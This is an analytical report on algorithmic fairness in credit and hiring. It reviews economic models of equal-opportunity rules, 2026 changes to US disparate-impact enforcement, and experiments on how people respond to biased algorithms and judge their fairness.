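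The two effects balance when a bad borrower costs the firm about 1.09. Under Fu and colleagues' general condition, this point lies between 1 and about 1.13 for every accuracy gap and cost level their formula allows, so equal opportunity can backfire even in a market that is not very risky. If L_P is greater than G_P and G_R together, the firm instead complies by rejecting good regular applicants, and the protected group's true positive rate is never higher than under equal treatment.

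In the safer market, the firm lends to more good borrowers from the protected group (34 out of every 100 applicants instead of 32), but also to more bad ones (10 instead of 6). Liu and colleagues assumed that a borrower's score rises by 75 points after repayment and falls by 150 after default. Under that assumption, the group's average score would rise by 10.5 points instead of 14.5.

### Adding a second period, applicants' responses and competition

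Accepting more protected applicants this year could give the firm more repayment records, and so a better algorithm next year. To capture this, Fu and colleagues add a second period, in which scores separate applicants better if the first-period threshold was lower. They again find that the firm buys less accuracy in both periods when the rule requires a bigger difference between thresholds.

The proof in their working paper is not fully convincing, because its formula for second-period profit appears to omit the extra learning that the protected group's lower threshold should produce. A numerical version, in which learning depends on the number of people approved, includes this extra learning and shows the same pattern for the values they tried. Whether equal opportunity produces more records depends on the market. In the safer market above, approvals in the protected group rise from 39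 to 44, but in the riskier one they fall from 22 to 14.

Both groups also have the same default rate in the two-period model, so equal opportunity can reduce spending on accuracy even when protected applicants are just as likely to repay as others. The direction of the effect is the same when the groups differ in size, but a smaller protected group costs the firm less in total because the extra losses come only from its members.

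Another extension assumes that equal opportunity encourages protected applicants to improve until their default rate matches the regular group's. The firm still buys more accuracy under equal treatment, partly because sorting applicants is worth more when more of them would default. The protected group could still be better off under equal opportunity, with fewer defaulters but a less accurate algorithm. But the assumed improvement is doubtful in this model, because protected people would have less reason to invest in becoming good applicants under equal opportunity. In the riskier market, being a good applicant raises their chance of a loan by only 17 percentage points under equal opportunity, compared with 30 under equal treatment.

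Fu and colleagues also replace the single firm with many identical ones that compete on interest rates until none makes a profit. Stricter fairness rules are again associated with lower accuracy. However, they treat every combination of interest rate and spending that yields zero profit as an equilibrium. With their cost formula, a firm at one of these points could make a profit by spending a little less, so it would have no reason to stay there. The extension is therefore little evidence of how competition would change the result.

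### How much depends on costs and scores

The finding that the protected group loses depends heavily on the cost formula. In the riskier market under equal treatment, the firm spends 32 on accuracy to earn 33. Because the profit is so small, a small drop in the return leads to a large cut in spending.

Suppose instead that cost rises with the cube of accuracy, scaled so that the firm chooses the same accuracy as before under equal treatment. Equal opportunity still reduces spending, but accuracy falls only from 0.29 to 0.28, and the protected group's true positive rate rises from 37% to 38% instead of falling to 22%. The two effects now balance when a bad borrower costs the firm about 1.8, not 1.09, so equal opportunity harms the protected group only in a much riskier market.

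The model's result also depends on the gap between the groups widening as the firm spends more. To show that algorithms predict less well for protected groups, Fu and colleagues tested several on 3,776 loan applications from the crowdfunding platform Prosper. The most accurate one predicted correctly for 73% of men and 65% of women. In a German credit dataset, the figures were 79% and 74%. These results measure the gap at only one level of spending, so they don't show whether it widens as a firm spends more. If predictions about the regular group were already nearly as accurate as they could be, more data might help mainly the protected group and narrow the gap. A firm under equal opportunity would then have more reason to spend than one under equal treatment.

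The evenly spread scores also matter because they make every applicant in a group's unclear range equally risky, so each one the firm adds costs it the same on average. If a score meant the same chance of repayment in both groups, as in the example of the lender with twenty applicants, the first people below the threshold would cost the firm almost nothing.

The firm in the model also gains nothing from being thought fair. In the riskier market, equal opportunity lowers its profit from about 0.96 to 0.54, so one additional good customer attracted by its reputation would more than make up the difference. But the firm would buy more accuracy only if the reputational gain grew with accuracy. Fu and colleagues also leave out firms that are themselves prejudiced, which they acknowledge are the main reason for anti-discrimination law.

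### Closing the accuracy gap

Fu and colleagues conclude that policy should reduce the accuracy gap itself. They say the gap may arise because the same facts predict repayment differently in the two groups, because the most informative data about the protected group cost more to collect, or because that group has few past borrowers to learn from.

In Fu and colleagues' model, the firm can buy only general accuracy. Suppose it could also pay to raise the protected group's separation rate. At a general accuracy of 0.3 in the riskier market, a small increase in that rate would be worth 11% more to the firm under equal opportunity than under equal treatment, and 50% more than with no rule. The firm accepts some bad borrowers to satisfy equal opportunity, and better separation would let it replace some of them with good ones. Hardt and colleagues' argument therefore holds for spending aimed at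 the protected group, even though Fu and colleagues' argument holds for spending on general accuracy.

A firm that has cut its spending on general accuracy gains little from improving the separation rate. With Fu and colleagues' cost formula, the firm in the riskier market cuts general accuracy so much under equal opportunity that improving the protected group's separation rate becomes about 43% less valuable than under equal treatment. With the steeper costs, improving that rate remains about 5% more valuable under equal opportunity.

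If the two separation rates were equal, a single threshold would satisfy both equal treatment and equal opportunity, so the two rules would no longer conflict. With the steeper costs, even a partial improvement in the protected group's rate, from 0.80 to 0.85, would raise its true positive rate by about 3 percentage points under either rule. This estimate does not account for who pays for the improvement.

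A regulator would have to word such a requirement carefully, because if it only required equal accuracy, a firm could comply by throwing away data about the regular group. A minimum standard of accuracy for the protected group would avoid this, although a firm might leave the market if meeting the standard cost too much. Some improvements could also conflict with equal treatment, since an algorithm may need data on group membership to learn that the same fact means different things in different groups.

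### Disparate treatment and disparate impact in US law

Fu and colleagues compare equal treatment, which they describe as the standard practice under US law, with a proposed alternative, equal opportunity. The law distinguishes disparate treatment, which is treating people differently because of their group, from disparate impact, which is using a neutral practice that disadvantages a group without a legitimate justification. Equal opportunity goes further than a ban on disparate impact, which lets a firm defend an unequal outcome as a business necessity. In the model, equal opportunity also requires a different threshold for each group, which is a form of disparate treatment.

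Disparate treatment remains illegal, but federal agencies moved away from enforcing disparate impact in 2026. In lending, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's rule *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), which took effect on July 21, provides that the federal credit discrimination law does not authorise disparate-impact claims. One of the Bureau's stated concerns is that the legal uncertainty created by such claims could deter lenders from innovating. Fu and colleagues reach a similar conclusion, but their reason is a lower return to accuracy. *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims* likewise ends that agency's disparate-impact claims but keeps those for disparate treatment.

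The Supreme Court has recognised disparate-impact claims in employment and housing but has never ruled on them in credit. In June, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) called the federal guidelines for employers unconstitutional. That opinion does not change the employment statute, and workers can still sue (Zheliabovskii, 2026, *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional*). In August, the federal housing department, HUD, was still only proposing to remove its disparate-impact rules and leave the matter to the courts.

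The lending rule also faces challenges in court. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts community development association filed the second lawsuit against it on October 29, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026).

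## Do real people respond to algorithms as the models assume?

Most of the people in the models so far are simulated. Researchers programmed them to train when training benefits them, game the score when that is easier, or leave when an algorithm serves them badly. Gemalmaz and Yin (2024), in *Understanding Decision Subjects' Engagement with and Perceived Fairness of AI Models*, gave real people two of these choices. Online workers in the United States applied repeatedly for imaginary loans, and could stop applying or pay to improve their credit scores.

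### A loan game with a biased lender

Each participant played a small business owner in either a red or a blue group. The starting credit score was random and fell in one of nine 50-point bands, from 300–350 up to 700–750. Everyone began with 600 coins. An application cost 50 coins and paid 100 if the bank's AI model approved it. After one compulsory application there were up to nine more rounds, and in each round the participant could do one of three things:

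- pay 5 coins for a chance to move up one band, and then apply;
- apply with the present score;
- stop for good.

In the first study an attempt to improve succeeded 44% of the time. Participants didn't know this figure and had to learn from experience.

Half the participants, roughly, faced a model that treated both groups alike. The others faced a model that favoured the red group at every score:

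| Credit score | Fair model, both groups | Biased model, red | Biased model, blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300–350 | 15% approved | 25% | 5% |
| 500–550 | 43% | 53% | 33% |
| 650–700 | 64% | 74% | 54% |
| 800–850 | 85% | 95% | 75% |

The bias was easy to see because, after every application, participants saw charts of the model's decisions on about 12,000 simulated applicants, with separate figures for red and blue applicants whose scores were close to their own.

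The second study changed how hard it was to improve. In one version the chance of success was 80% in the lowest band and fell to 8% near the top, and in the other version it rose from 8% to 80%. The third study went back to a constant 44% but replaced red and blue with men and women, using each participant's own gender, and the biased model favoured men. (Participants in that study believed that their bonus depended on their coins, but the researchers paid everyone the same, so as not to underpay women.)

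In the table, "favoured" and "disfavoured" refer to the two groups under the biased model. The fairness rating is the sum of six survey answers and ranges from 6 to 30.

| Study | Participants | Applications: fair model / favoured / disfavoured | Attempts to improve: fair model / favoured / disfavoured | Effect of being disfavoured on the fairness rating (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: constant difficulty | 368 | 6.2 / 6.9 / 6.3 | 4.1 / 4.6 / 3.6 | −1.4 (−2.8 to −0.1) |
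| 2: easier at low scores | 328 | 7.0 / 7.1 / 6.3 | 4.9 / 4.9 / 4.5 | −0.6 (−1.9 to 0.6) |
| 2: harder at low scores | 385 | 6.4 / 6.3 / 6.5 | 3.7 / 3.4 / 4.0 | −2.1 (−3.4 to −0.9) |
| 3: gender | 416 | 6.5 / 7.0 / 6.6 | 4.2 / 4.2 / 4.0 | −1.4 (−2.7 to −0.2) |

Bias in the model had no statistically reliable effect on how often people applied or tried to improve in any of the studies. People hurt by the bias rated the model as less fair, except where low scorers could improve easily. People helped by it rated the biased model about as fair as others rated the unbiased one, even when they were men who could see that the model was rejecting women with the same scores.

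### What a coin-counting participant would have done

The result for improvement looks like evidence against the investment models, but it isn't. What counts in those models is how much qualifying raises a person's chance of acceptance. The biased model added 10 percentage points to every red applicant's chance and took 10 from every blue applicant's, so moving up one band was worth 7 points to both. An attempt to improve therefore raised expected winnings by

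0.44 × 0.07 × 100 = 3.08 coins per application.

Investing costs 5 coins and pays off for anyone, red or blue, who will apply at least twice more. So the models also predict that people who keep applying will invest equally, whichever group they are in.

The experiment does not test the more important prediction, that people invest less when qualifying makes less difference to their chances. Testing it would require a model less sensitive to the score in one group. For example, if each band added 3 points for blue applicants, an attempt would be worth 1.32 coins per application, and blue participants would need at least four more applications to make it pay.

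The decision to quit is different, because the bias did change the payoff from applying. An application breaks even at a 50% chance of approval. Allowing for improvement, a participant who knew all the odds and wanted the most coins on average would keep applying after the compulsory application if her score started at 400 or more in the red group, 500 or more under the fair model, and 550 or more in the blue group. With all nine starting bands equally common, favoured participants would then apply 7.5 times on average and disfavoured ones 4.7 times, a gap of 2.8 applications.

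The actual gap was 0.65 applications in the first study and 0.43 in the third. People seem to have responded only weakly to their chances, whatever the cause. In the first study, participants applied about 0.22 more times for each extra band in their starting score, a difference of 1.8 applications between the bottom and top bands. A participant trying only to earn the most coins would have applied once from the bottom band and ten times from the top.

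This weak response can account for the whole gap between the groups. A difference of 20 percentage points in approval equals nearly three bands, which at 0.22 applications per band comes to roughly the 0.65 that separated the red and blue groups. Bias may therefore have mattered about as much as any other change in the odds of the same size, and the study was too small to distinguish such an effect from zero. In the combined published means for all four comparisons, favoured participants applied about 0.4 more times than disfavoured ones (95% interval −0.1 to 0.9) and made about 0.2 more attempts to improve (−0.3 to 0.6). These figures rule out mass withdrawal, but they're compatible with a modest effect that would add up over many rounds in a model like Hashimoto and colleagues'.

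### When leaving was the only response

By contrast, Gemalmaz and Yin had found in 2022 that whether the model favoured participants' group significantly affected how long they stayed and how fair they thought the model was. Participants in that experiment could leave but could not improve.

Gemalmaz and Yin suggest that the chance to improve makes people think more about what they can earn and less about whether the model is fair. A disfavoured participant may dislike the lender but still earn more by raising her score than by leaving with nothing.

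A simpler possibility is that the option to improve gives disfavoured people a financial reason to stay, without changing what they think about. Take a blue participant with a score of 550–600, whose chance of approval is 40%. If she can't improve, she loses 10 coins on average every time she applies, and should stop. If she can improve, staying is worth about 10 coins to her over the nine remaining rounds. Neither explanation has been properly tested, because no single experiment randomly gave only some participants the option to improve. Any other difference between the 2022 and 2024 experiments could be responsible.

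The stakes were also small. Participants' coins were worth $2 per 500, so a successful application earned 20 cents and an attempt to improve cost 2 cents. The biased model cost a blue participant 4 cents per application compared with the fair one. The median participant in the first study earned $4.30 for 27 minutes' work.

It is hard to say which way this biases the result. Protesting cost participants little in the game and they still didn't do it, which might suggest that they would put up with even more from a real lender if they badly needed the loan. But someone refused a mortgage has much stronger reasons to be angry than someone who has lost 4 cents. Real borrowers can also usually try another bank, whereas participants who quit the game earned nothing more. Gemalmaz and Yin expect perceived fairness to matter more for retention where lenders compete, and they point out that online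 workers may be unusually focused on pay.

Improvement in the game was also a quick purchase. Nobody had to study for a year or live on less to pay off a debt, and discouragement seems most likely to show in long efforts of that kind. Because nobody in the game repays a loan, there is no difference between becoming a better borrower and merely buying a better score. The experiment therefore measures willingness to pay for a higher score, which covers both investment and gaming.

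For a firm, equal participation is poor evidence of fairness. Gemalmaz and Yin suggest that a firm could keep disfavoured users for a while by advising them on how to improve, though they stress that this would not replace fixing the bias.

### Adapting to a rule nobody has seen

The gaming models mostly assume that people know the scoring rule, or at least receive some signal about it. A job applicant who learns only that "an AI" will assess her has to guess what it values. In *AI assessment changes human behavior*, Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025) report 12 studies with 13,342 people. They found that people tend to assume AI values analytical thinking over intuition and emotion, and to describe themselves accordingly.

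One study measured people twice, at least four days apart, and 1,138 completed both sessions. In the first session, some described how they approach tasks with no mention of an assessment, while others did so for a human assessor or an AI. On a 7-point scale, they rated their own analytical thinking at an average of 5.42 with no assessment, 5.60 for a human and 5.85 for an AI. Expecting to be assessed therefore raised self-ratings by 0.18 points when the assessor was human and 0.43 points when it was an AI.

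Such shifts can change who gets the job. If an employer selected only people who rated themselves above 6, 27% of participants would qualify with an AI assessor but not with a human one. Part of that 27% is probably ordinary inconsistency, since people rarely give identical answers when asked the same questions on two different days.

Because people have little at stake when they answer a survey, Goergen and colleagues also gave participants something to compete for. They told 1,789 online workers that their answers would decide whether they entered an exclusive pool of research participants. Each worker ranked eight attributes, four of them analytical, from most to least characteristic of themselves. The ranks of the four analytical attributes add up to 10 if they all come first and 26 if they all come last. The median total was 16 when an algorithm would judge the ranking and 18 when a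 person would, a small but clear difference.

Two pieces of evidence come from real hiring. Goergen and colleagues advertised an event-planning job on the freelancing site Upwork, with an AI assessor in one version and a human assessor in the other. The 278 applicants rated themselves 4.41 on average when the assessor was an AI and 4.02 when it was a human, though the site did not allow true random assignment. Goergen and colleagues also surveyed 1,421 people who had just taken a game-based hiring test from the software company Equalture, which hadn't said who or what would assess them. The more applicants suspected an algorithm, the more they reported having adjusted their behaviour, but the correlation was only 0.12, meaning suspicion accounted for less than 2% of the variation in adjustment.

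The change in behaviour depends on what people believe about the algorithm, not on what it does. When participants first wrote down reasons why their expectations of the algorithm might be wrong, the difference between AI and human assessment disappeared. When they had to explain why an algorithm might be able to focus on emotion and intuition, they presented themselves as slightly less analytical than people facing a human did. Promising that a human would make the final decision reduced the effect of AI assessment by about half in the ranking task.

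This is closer to gaming than to investment, because nobody becomes more analytical by reading who the assessor is. But applicants are guessing what the assessor wants, and they can guess wrong. In Avasarala and colleagues' model of a hidden rule, people's errors about the rule are random, whereas a belief that most applicants share shifts their behaviour in the same direction. An employer that used an AI to find intuitive event planners would see too few, and some good candidates would miss out on the job because they had played down their intuition.

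The models of unequal gaming also assume that one group can game an algorithm more easily than another, but there is little evidence on whether this is true. In a sample of 1,166 people chosen to match the US population, age was the only characteristic that clearly changed the effect, which was stronger in younger people and faded at about age 62. But calling oneself analytical is free, and groups that respond alike to a free adjustment could still differ greatly when an adjustment costs money, as a test preparation course does.

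### Cashiers and biased managers

In Coate and Loury's model, an employer's low opinion of a group leads its members to train less, which then confirms the opinion. There is good field evidence of a related process, although it doesn't involve algorithms. Glover, Pallais and Pariente (2017), in *Discrimination as a Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, studied 204 new cashiers in 34 French grocery stores, about 28% of whom had North African or sub-Saharan African names.

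The cashiers worked with different managers on different days and had no say in their schedules, which a computer program set to match expected demand. The pairing of cashiers and managers was therefore close to random. The managers took an implicit association test, which measures how much faster somebody sorts words when North African names share a side of the screen with words like "incompetent" than when French names do. The average manager scored 1.35 standard deviations from neutral, toward bias against minorities.

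Biased managers might simply be bad managers for all cashiers. Glover and colleagues therefore compared how minority and other cashiers' performance changed between the same more and less biased managers. The last column gives the difference between the two groups' changes for a manager who is one standard deviation more biased.

| Measure | Average for all cashiers | Effect on minority cashiers, relative to others |
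|---|---|---|
| Absence | 1.6% of shifts | +1.0 percentage point |
| Minutes worked beyond schedule, when present | about 0 | −3.3 |
| Items scanned per minute | 18.5 | −0.28 |
| Seconds between customers | 28.7 | +1.2 |

Most of the lost minutes came after the end of the shift, when managers could ask cashiers to stay on. Glover and colleagues estimate that without the bias, minority cashiers would have worked 2.5% longer and, because the stores paid by time worked, earned 2.5% more. These are probably underestimates, because the same person's scores on two such bias tests correlate at only about 0.56, and this noise shrinks the measured effects.

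The mechanism was apparently neglect, in that managers who rarely speak to a cashier seem to get less effort from her. Former minority cashiers were less likely to remember biased managers, and cashiers generally worked better under managers they later remembered. The minority cashiers did not report that biased managers had disliked them or given them worse tasks.

So the evidence from the stores confirms that a low opinion can lower the performance of the people it concerns, but through a different channel from the one in the models. In Coate and Loury's model, workers give up on training because it won't be rewarded. The cashiers had the same skills from one day to the next, but worked less hard on days with a biased manager. Any skills they failed to acquire because of biased managers would be missing whichever manager was on duty, so comparing days can't detect that effect. It's also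 unclear what would happen if an algorithm took over the managers' evaluations, since it wouldn't feel awkward about talking to minority cashiers but wouldn't chat with them either.

A hiring algorithm trained on such records would underestimate how productive minority cashiers can be. Over all shifts, minority and majority cashiers performed equally well, so the algorithm would rate the two groups the same. But on days with unbiased managers, minority cashiers served an estimated 9% more customers than their colleagues. The stores had probably held minority applicants to a higher standard, and the managers' bias then hid the difference. An audit that compared average performance would miss both problems.

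### Affirmative action and study effort

Affirmative action resembles a fairness rule that lowers the threshold for one group, and researchers have observed how students respond to it, though again no algorithm is involved. In theory, a lower threshold can either raise or reduce effort. Suppose a term of hard study adds 10 points to a student's score, and the cut-off for a disadvantaged group falls from 80 to 70. A student who would score 62 without studying could not have reached 80, but can now get in by studying. A student who would score 72 without studying no longer needs to study to get in.

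Cotton, Hickman and Price (2022), in *Affirmative Action and Human Capital Investment*, found both responses in a field experiment. They paid students according to their rank in a mathematics exam and tracked how much each one studied on a mathematics website. An affirmative action policy for disadvantaged students raised study effort and exam results for most of those it targeted, but results fell among the most able of them. Study activity and results rose on average.

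The declining results at the top are a mild form of the problem Coate and Loury feared, where a lowered standard makes effort unnecessary. In this experiment, the lowered standard discouraged too few students to outweigh those it encouraged. A policy generous enough to admit nearly everyone in the group could discourage more effort than it encourages.

Evidence from university admissions is similar, though the stakes are far higher. *Affirmative Action and Precollege Human Capital* (Akhtari, Bau and Laliberté, 2024) studies how school pupils responded after a Supreme Court ruling allowed three states to bring back affirmative action. It finds positive effects for both white students and underrepresented minorities in nationwide data on the SAT, the standard US admissions test. In Texas, the racial gaps in grades, attendance and college applications narrowed. The gains for minority students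 were mostly in the top half of the test-score distribution, where the policy most increased the return to studying.

This is the best support so far for the central assumption of the investment models, since effort rose most where working harder made the most difference. It is also more consistent with the experiment than it may seem, because a student in the top half of all test-takers may still be unsure of a place at a selective university, while the ablest students in the experiment could expect to win their prizes with less work.

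Antonovics and Backes, in *The effect of banning affirmative action on human capital accumulation*, compared SAT scores and school grades before and after the University of California ended race-based affirmative action in 1998. They found little evidence that achievement fell or that the racial gap widened, although a ban might be expected to lower effort if bringing the policy back raised it.

There are several ways to reconcile the two results. A university that may no longer consider race can still favour students from poor families or weak schools, and a ban would then change minority students' chances by less than its wording suggests. Students may also be slow to notice a change in admissions rules. And the California study covers students who were heading for college. If the ban led some weaker students to give up on college altogether, they would have dropped out of the comparison,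 and the average of those who remained would have looked better than it should. (The Supreme Court has since ruled explicit racial preferences in admissions unconstitutional, so the question now concerns the whole country.)

### Which assumptions have evidence behind them

| What the models assume | Evidence from real people | Status |
|---|---|---|
| People invest more when qualifying improves their chances more | Students' effort rose most where affirmative action raised the return to it, but California's ban had little visible effect | Mostly supported, in education |
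| A bias that leaves the return to investing unchanged leaves investment unchanged | Disfavoured participants in the loan game tried to improve about as often as others | Consistent, though a small effect remains possible |
| People respond to their chances as strongly as their payoffs warrant | Participants in the loan game barely adjusted how often they applied | Contradicted, at small stakes |
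| People leave an algorithm that serves them badly | They did when they could only leave, but not reliably when they could also improve | Mixed |
| People know the rule, or err about it at random | Applicants facing an AI act on a shared guess | Contradicted when the rule is secret |
| A low opinion of a group lowers its performance | French cashiers worked less under biased managers | Supported for human managers |
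| Higher error rates discourage investment; being accepted changes later investment | None of these studies varied or isolated either one | Untested here |

The weak response to payoffs matters for the theory because it can leave only one lasting outcome. In the example with the three-result test, 14% of a group trains under strict employers and 42% under lenient ones, and employers are lenient once a third of the group is qualified. Both outcomes can last because training responds so strongly to how employers behave. If people responded only a fifth as strongly, as the loan players did when deciding whether to keep applying, and training varied around the same midpoint of 28%, about 25% would train under strict employers and 31% under lenient ones. Neither share reaches a third, so employers would always end up strict. If the midpoint were 38%, the shares would be about 35% and 41%, and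 employers would always end up lenient. A group's outcome would then depend on its training costs and the quality of the test, and much less on employers' initial beliefs.

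## When do people think an algorithm is unfair, and what do they do about it?

Participants in the loan game saw charts of how the lender treated each group. Real applicants rarely see such charts, so they judge a lender by their own result, what the firm tells them and what happened to people they know. Perceived unfairness can therefore differ from measured unfairness, a gap in selection or error rates that an auditor could calculate.

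### Passing matters more than bias

Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020), in *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, compared how a measured bias and a person's own result affect how fair they think an algorithm is. They told 579 American workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's site for small online jobs, that an algorithm would decide who got the site's Master qualification, which gives access to better-paid tasks. Some workers saw a table with error rates of about 6% for every group. Others saw error rates of 2.6% for men and 10.7% for women, and of 0.7% for white people and 5.8% for Hispanic people. The researchers then told each worker that they had passed or failed, but had chosen the result at random.

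On a 7-point scale, failing lowered the fairness rating by 1.03 points (95% interval 0.82 to 1.25), while biased error rates lowered it by 0.40 (0.18 to 0.62). For a worker who had expected to pass, the estimates imply these average ratings:

| Result | Equal error rates | Unequal error rates |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 4.9 | 4.5 |
| Failed | 3.9 | 3.5 |

People who passed a biased test thought their test was fairer than people who failed an unbiased test thought theirs was. If the same effects held for a firm's applicants, a biased firm that accepted 80% of them would get the same average fairness rating as an unbiased firm that accepted 42%.

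The experiment may understate how much people dislike bias, because it showed workers error rates, which count people wrongly passed as well as people wrongly failed. Workers who saw a 10.7% error rate for women couldn't tell whether the algorithm was harsh or lenient towards women. A table of acceptance rates might have bothered them more.

The reaction to bias also depended on who had built the algorithm. Bias lowered the rating by about 1.1 points when the site had bought the algorithm from an outside company, but made almost no difference when the site's own staff had built it. These figures are for an algorithm with hand-written rules, no published details and no human review. Publishing details of how the algorithm worked made the drop in rating due to bias about half a point larger. Neither publishing details nor the choice of builder had a reliable effect on the average rating.

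*Perceptions of algorithmic criteria* (2024) finds that people consider hiring algorithms procedurally fairest when they ignore group membership, and tend to think better of companies that use such algorithms. Equal opportunity and demographic parity generally need a separate threshold for each group, so a firm that adopts either rule may look less fair even if it narrows a measured gap.

In a hiring experiment by Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025), information about systemic injustice changed how discriminatory participants thought an algorithm was, and the effect depended on the participants' own group.

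### Explanations, appeals and human review

A firm that can't give everyone a favourable result can still change how it explains and reviews its decisions. Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, asked 267 people to read about Kim, a fictional applicant whose online loan request a bank had rejected. They varied four things:

- whether the bank explained how much each fact had counted and what would have led to approval;
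- whether a bank employee checked cases in which the algorithm had low confidence;
- whether Kim could appeal, either by adding information or by asking a different person to decide;
- whether the loan was for a house or a holiday.

Explanations made the information Kim received seem much fairer, and accounted for about 22% of the variation in those ratings that the other factors left unexplained. The right to appeal made the procedure seem fairer (14% by the same measure), and the two kinds of appeal worked about equally well. A one-point rise in the procedure's fairness rating predicted a rise of about 0.87 points in overall fairness, compared with 0.27 points for the information's rating.

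The employee's checks had no detectable effect, and the data were about seven times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one. Wang and colleagues found no benefit from human review either. In Yurrita and colleagues' exploratory analysis, human involvement may even have made the process seem less consistent and more biased. *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025) reports a later experiment with 223 people, which suggests that it matters who the reviewer is. Of the reviewer characteristics that the experiment varied, only the reviewer's profile changed how able and honest the person seemed, and those impressions in turn affected perceived fairness.

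The benefit of appeals is less certain than the 2023 result suggests. Participants in the version without an appeal read that the bank had ruled one out for lack of time, which could have annoyed them more than if appeals hadn't been mentioned. Yurrita and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which none of the appeal designs improved perceived fairness. Participants were also judging a decision about Kim, a stranger, so they had no personal loss to resent. Someone who has just lost a house may care less about a clear explanation than they did.

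Explanations can also make an unfair process look fair. *Denied by an (Unexplainable) Algorithm* (2020) reports a field experiment with a technology firm and several online experiments, which compared explanations of how an algorithm decides with explanations of why the firm uses it. Participants considered the "why" explanations fair when the algorithm had a fair goal, even if its mechanism was unfair. A firm could therefore seem fairer without changing its decisions.

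### Who gets the blame?

People tend to be angrier about discrimination by a person than about the same discrimination by an algorithm. In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, Bigman, Wilson and colleagues told 770 Americans about a technology company that hired almost no women because the first round of screening gave women low ratings. Some participants read that a personnel specialist had done the screening, and others that a self-learning algorithm had. Outrage averaged 73 out of 100 for the specialist and 61 for the algorithm.

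Participants also rated the algorithm as less prejudiced, at 59 compared with 75, and this difference statistically accounted for the whole gap in outrage. The researchers found no significant gap among the first 240 people they recruited, and then enlarged the sample. But the same pattern appeared in five further experiments on race, age or gender. In the largest, with 1,503 people in the United Kingdom, the gap was about a quarter of a standard deviation.

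Weaker outrage at the discrimination doesn't necessarily protect the company. In another experiment, 458 people rated their outrage at the company's hiring practices twice:

| Who screened the applicants | Before learning of the discrimination | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | 24 | 65 |
| Personnel specialist | 11 | 60 |

Outrage rose less when an algorithm had discriminated, but it started higher because many people already disliked the use of an algorithm for hiring. The difference in final outrage was not statistically significant. When other participants judged two discriminating companies side by side, they were slightly less negative about the one that used an algorithm (54 compared with 60).

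They also gave companies less credit for an algorithm's good results. A company whose screening favoured women and produced high gender equality got a positive rating of 51 if a person had done the screening and 42 if an algorithm had. A firm that adopts a fairness rule to improve its reputation may therefore gain less than it expects.

People tend to be less outraged when an algorithm discriminates than when a human does, but this difference can disappear if they think badly of the programmers' company. On a 7-point scale, outrage was 5.8 both for a human discriminator and for an algorithm from a company known for treating women badly. It was 5.5 when participants knew nothing about the programmers and 5.0 when the programmers came from a company known for treating women well. Bigman and colleagues also found that people were less likely to hold a company legally liable for discrimination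 by an algorithm than by a human.

Marketing researchers find similar leniency after other kinds of mistakes. *When Algorithms Fail* (Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi, 2021) reports eight experiments in which consumers reacted less negatively to a brand when an algorithm, rather than a person, caused a harmful error. The paper's explanation is that people see an algorithm as having less of a mind, so they hold it less responsible for the error and for the harm to the brand. Consumers are less forgiving if the algorithm has been given human traits, uses machine learning, or does a task that is subjective or involves interaction with customers.

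Many lending and hiring systems use machine learning, and choosing employees is partly subjective, so these exceptions could cover much of the field. But the evidence conflicts. Bigman and colleagues' algorithm was self-learning and did a hiring task, yet it caused less outrage than a person did. When they described an algorithm as humanlike, participants thought it was more prejudiced but were no more outraged.

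In *When Algorithms Go Bad* (2021), a summary of their research, Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi advise firms to publicise technological supervision of an algorithm, because consumers react less negatively to an error when such supervision exists. They advise against publicising human supervision. This advice fits the weak results for human review in the fairness experiments.

### When one failure discredits other algorithms

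People may blame a failing algorithm less than a failing person and still draw broader conclusions from its failure. Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023), in *Algorithmic Transference*, ran 13 preregistered studies with 3,724 participants on government uses of AI, such as benefit allocation and law enforcement. Participants generalised from one algorithm's failure to other algorithms more than from one person's failure to other people. Longoni and colleagues attribute this to people seeing AI systems as more alike than humans are.

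To use invented numbers, suppose ten offices each employ a clerk. One clerk fails, and trust falls by 30 points in that clerk and by 1 point in each of the other nine, a total loss of 39. If the offices used algorithms instead, trust might fall by only 20 points in the algorithm that failed but by 5 points in each of the other nine, a total loss of 65. The total loss is larger even though the failing algorithm is blamed less than the clerk was, and 45 of the 65 points are lost by offices that did nothing wrong.

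This spillover weakens each organisation's reason to prevent failures, because others bear much of the harm. A careful organisation also can't fully protect its reputation by improving its own algorithm. It is uncertain how far this applies to private firms, because Longoni and colleagues studied government services, and customers may distinguish more carefully between competing brands.

Some failures probably reduce people's trust in an algorithm more than others. A study whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024) finds that people infer too much from an AI's failure at a task humans find easy, because they assume that the same tasks are hard for AIs and humans. Amazon's abandoned recruitment algorithm marked down applications containing the word "women's", a mistake that most people would think easy to avoid. Such a mistake might make people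 doubt everything else the system does, although the study did not test reactions to bias.

### How a fair firm can look worse than a biased one

People can also distrust an algorithm that is fair. Zubcsek, Ukanwa and Rand (2023), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Service Failure*, note that laws typically leave it to firms to find and remove bias, and that nobody systematically monitors the results. Customers therefore ask people they know. In the paper's mathematical model, beliefs about bias spread through social networks, and under certain conditions people think a firm with a fair algorithm is less fair than a firm with a biased one.

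A simple example, made up for this report, shows one way this can happen. A fair firm accepts 50% of applicants from each of two groups, A and B. A biased firm accepts 90% of applicants from A and all applicants from B. Each customer knows two applicants from each group and suspects bias against A if more of the B applicants they know were accepted than the A applicants.

At the fair firm, chance alone produces that pattern for 31% of customers. At the biased firm, a customer sees it only if at least one of the two A applicants failed, which has a probability of 1 − 0.9² = 19%. The fair firm looks worse because it rejects more people, so the pattern appears by chance more often. If every customer knew 20 applicants from each group, 44% would suspect the fair firm and 88% the biased one, so the biased firm would correctly look worse. Many customers would still wrongly suspect the fair firm,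 because they treat any difference as bias.

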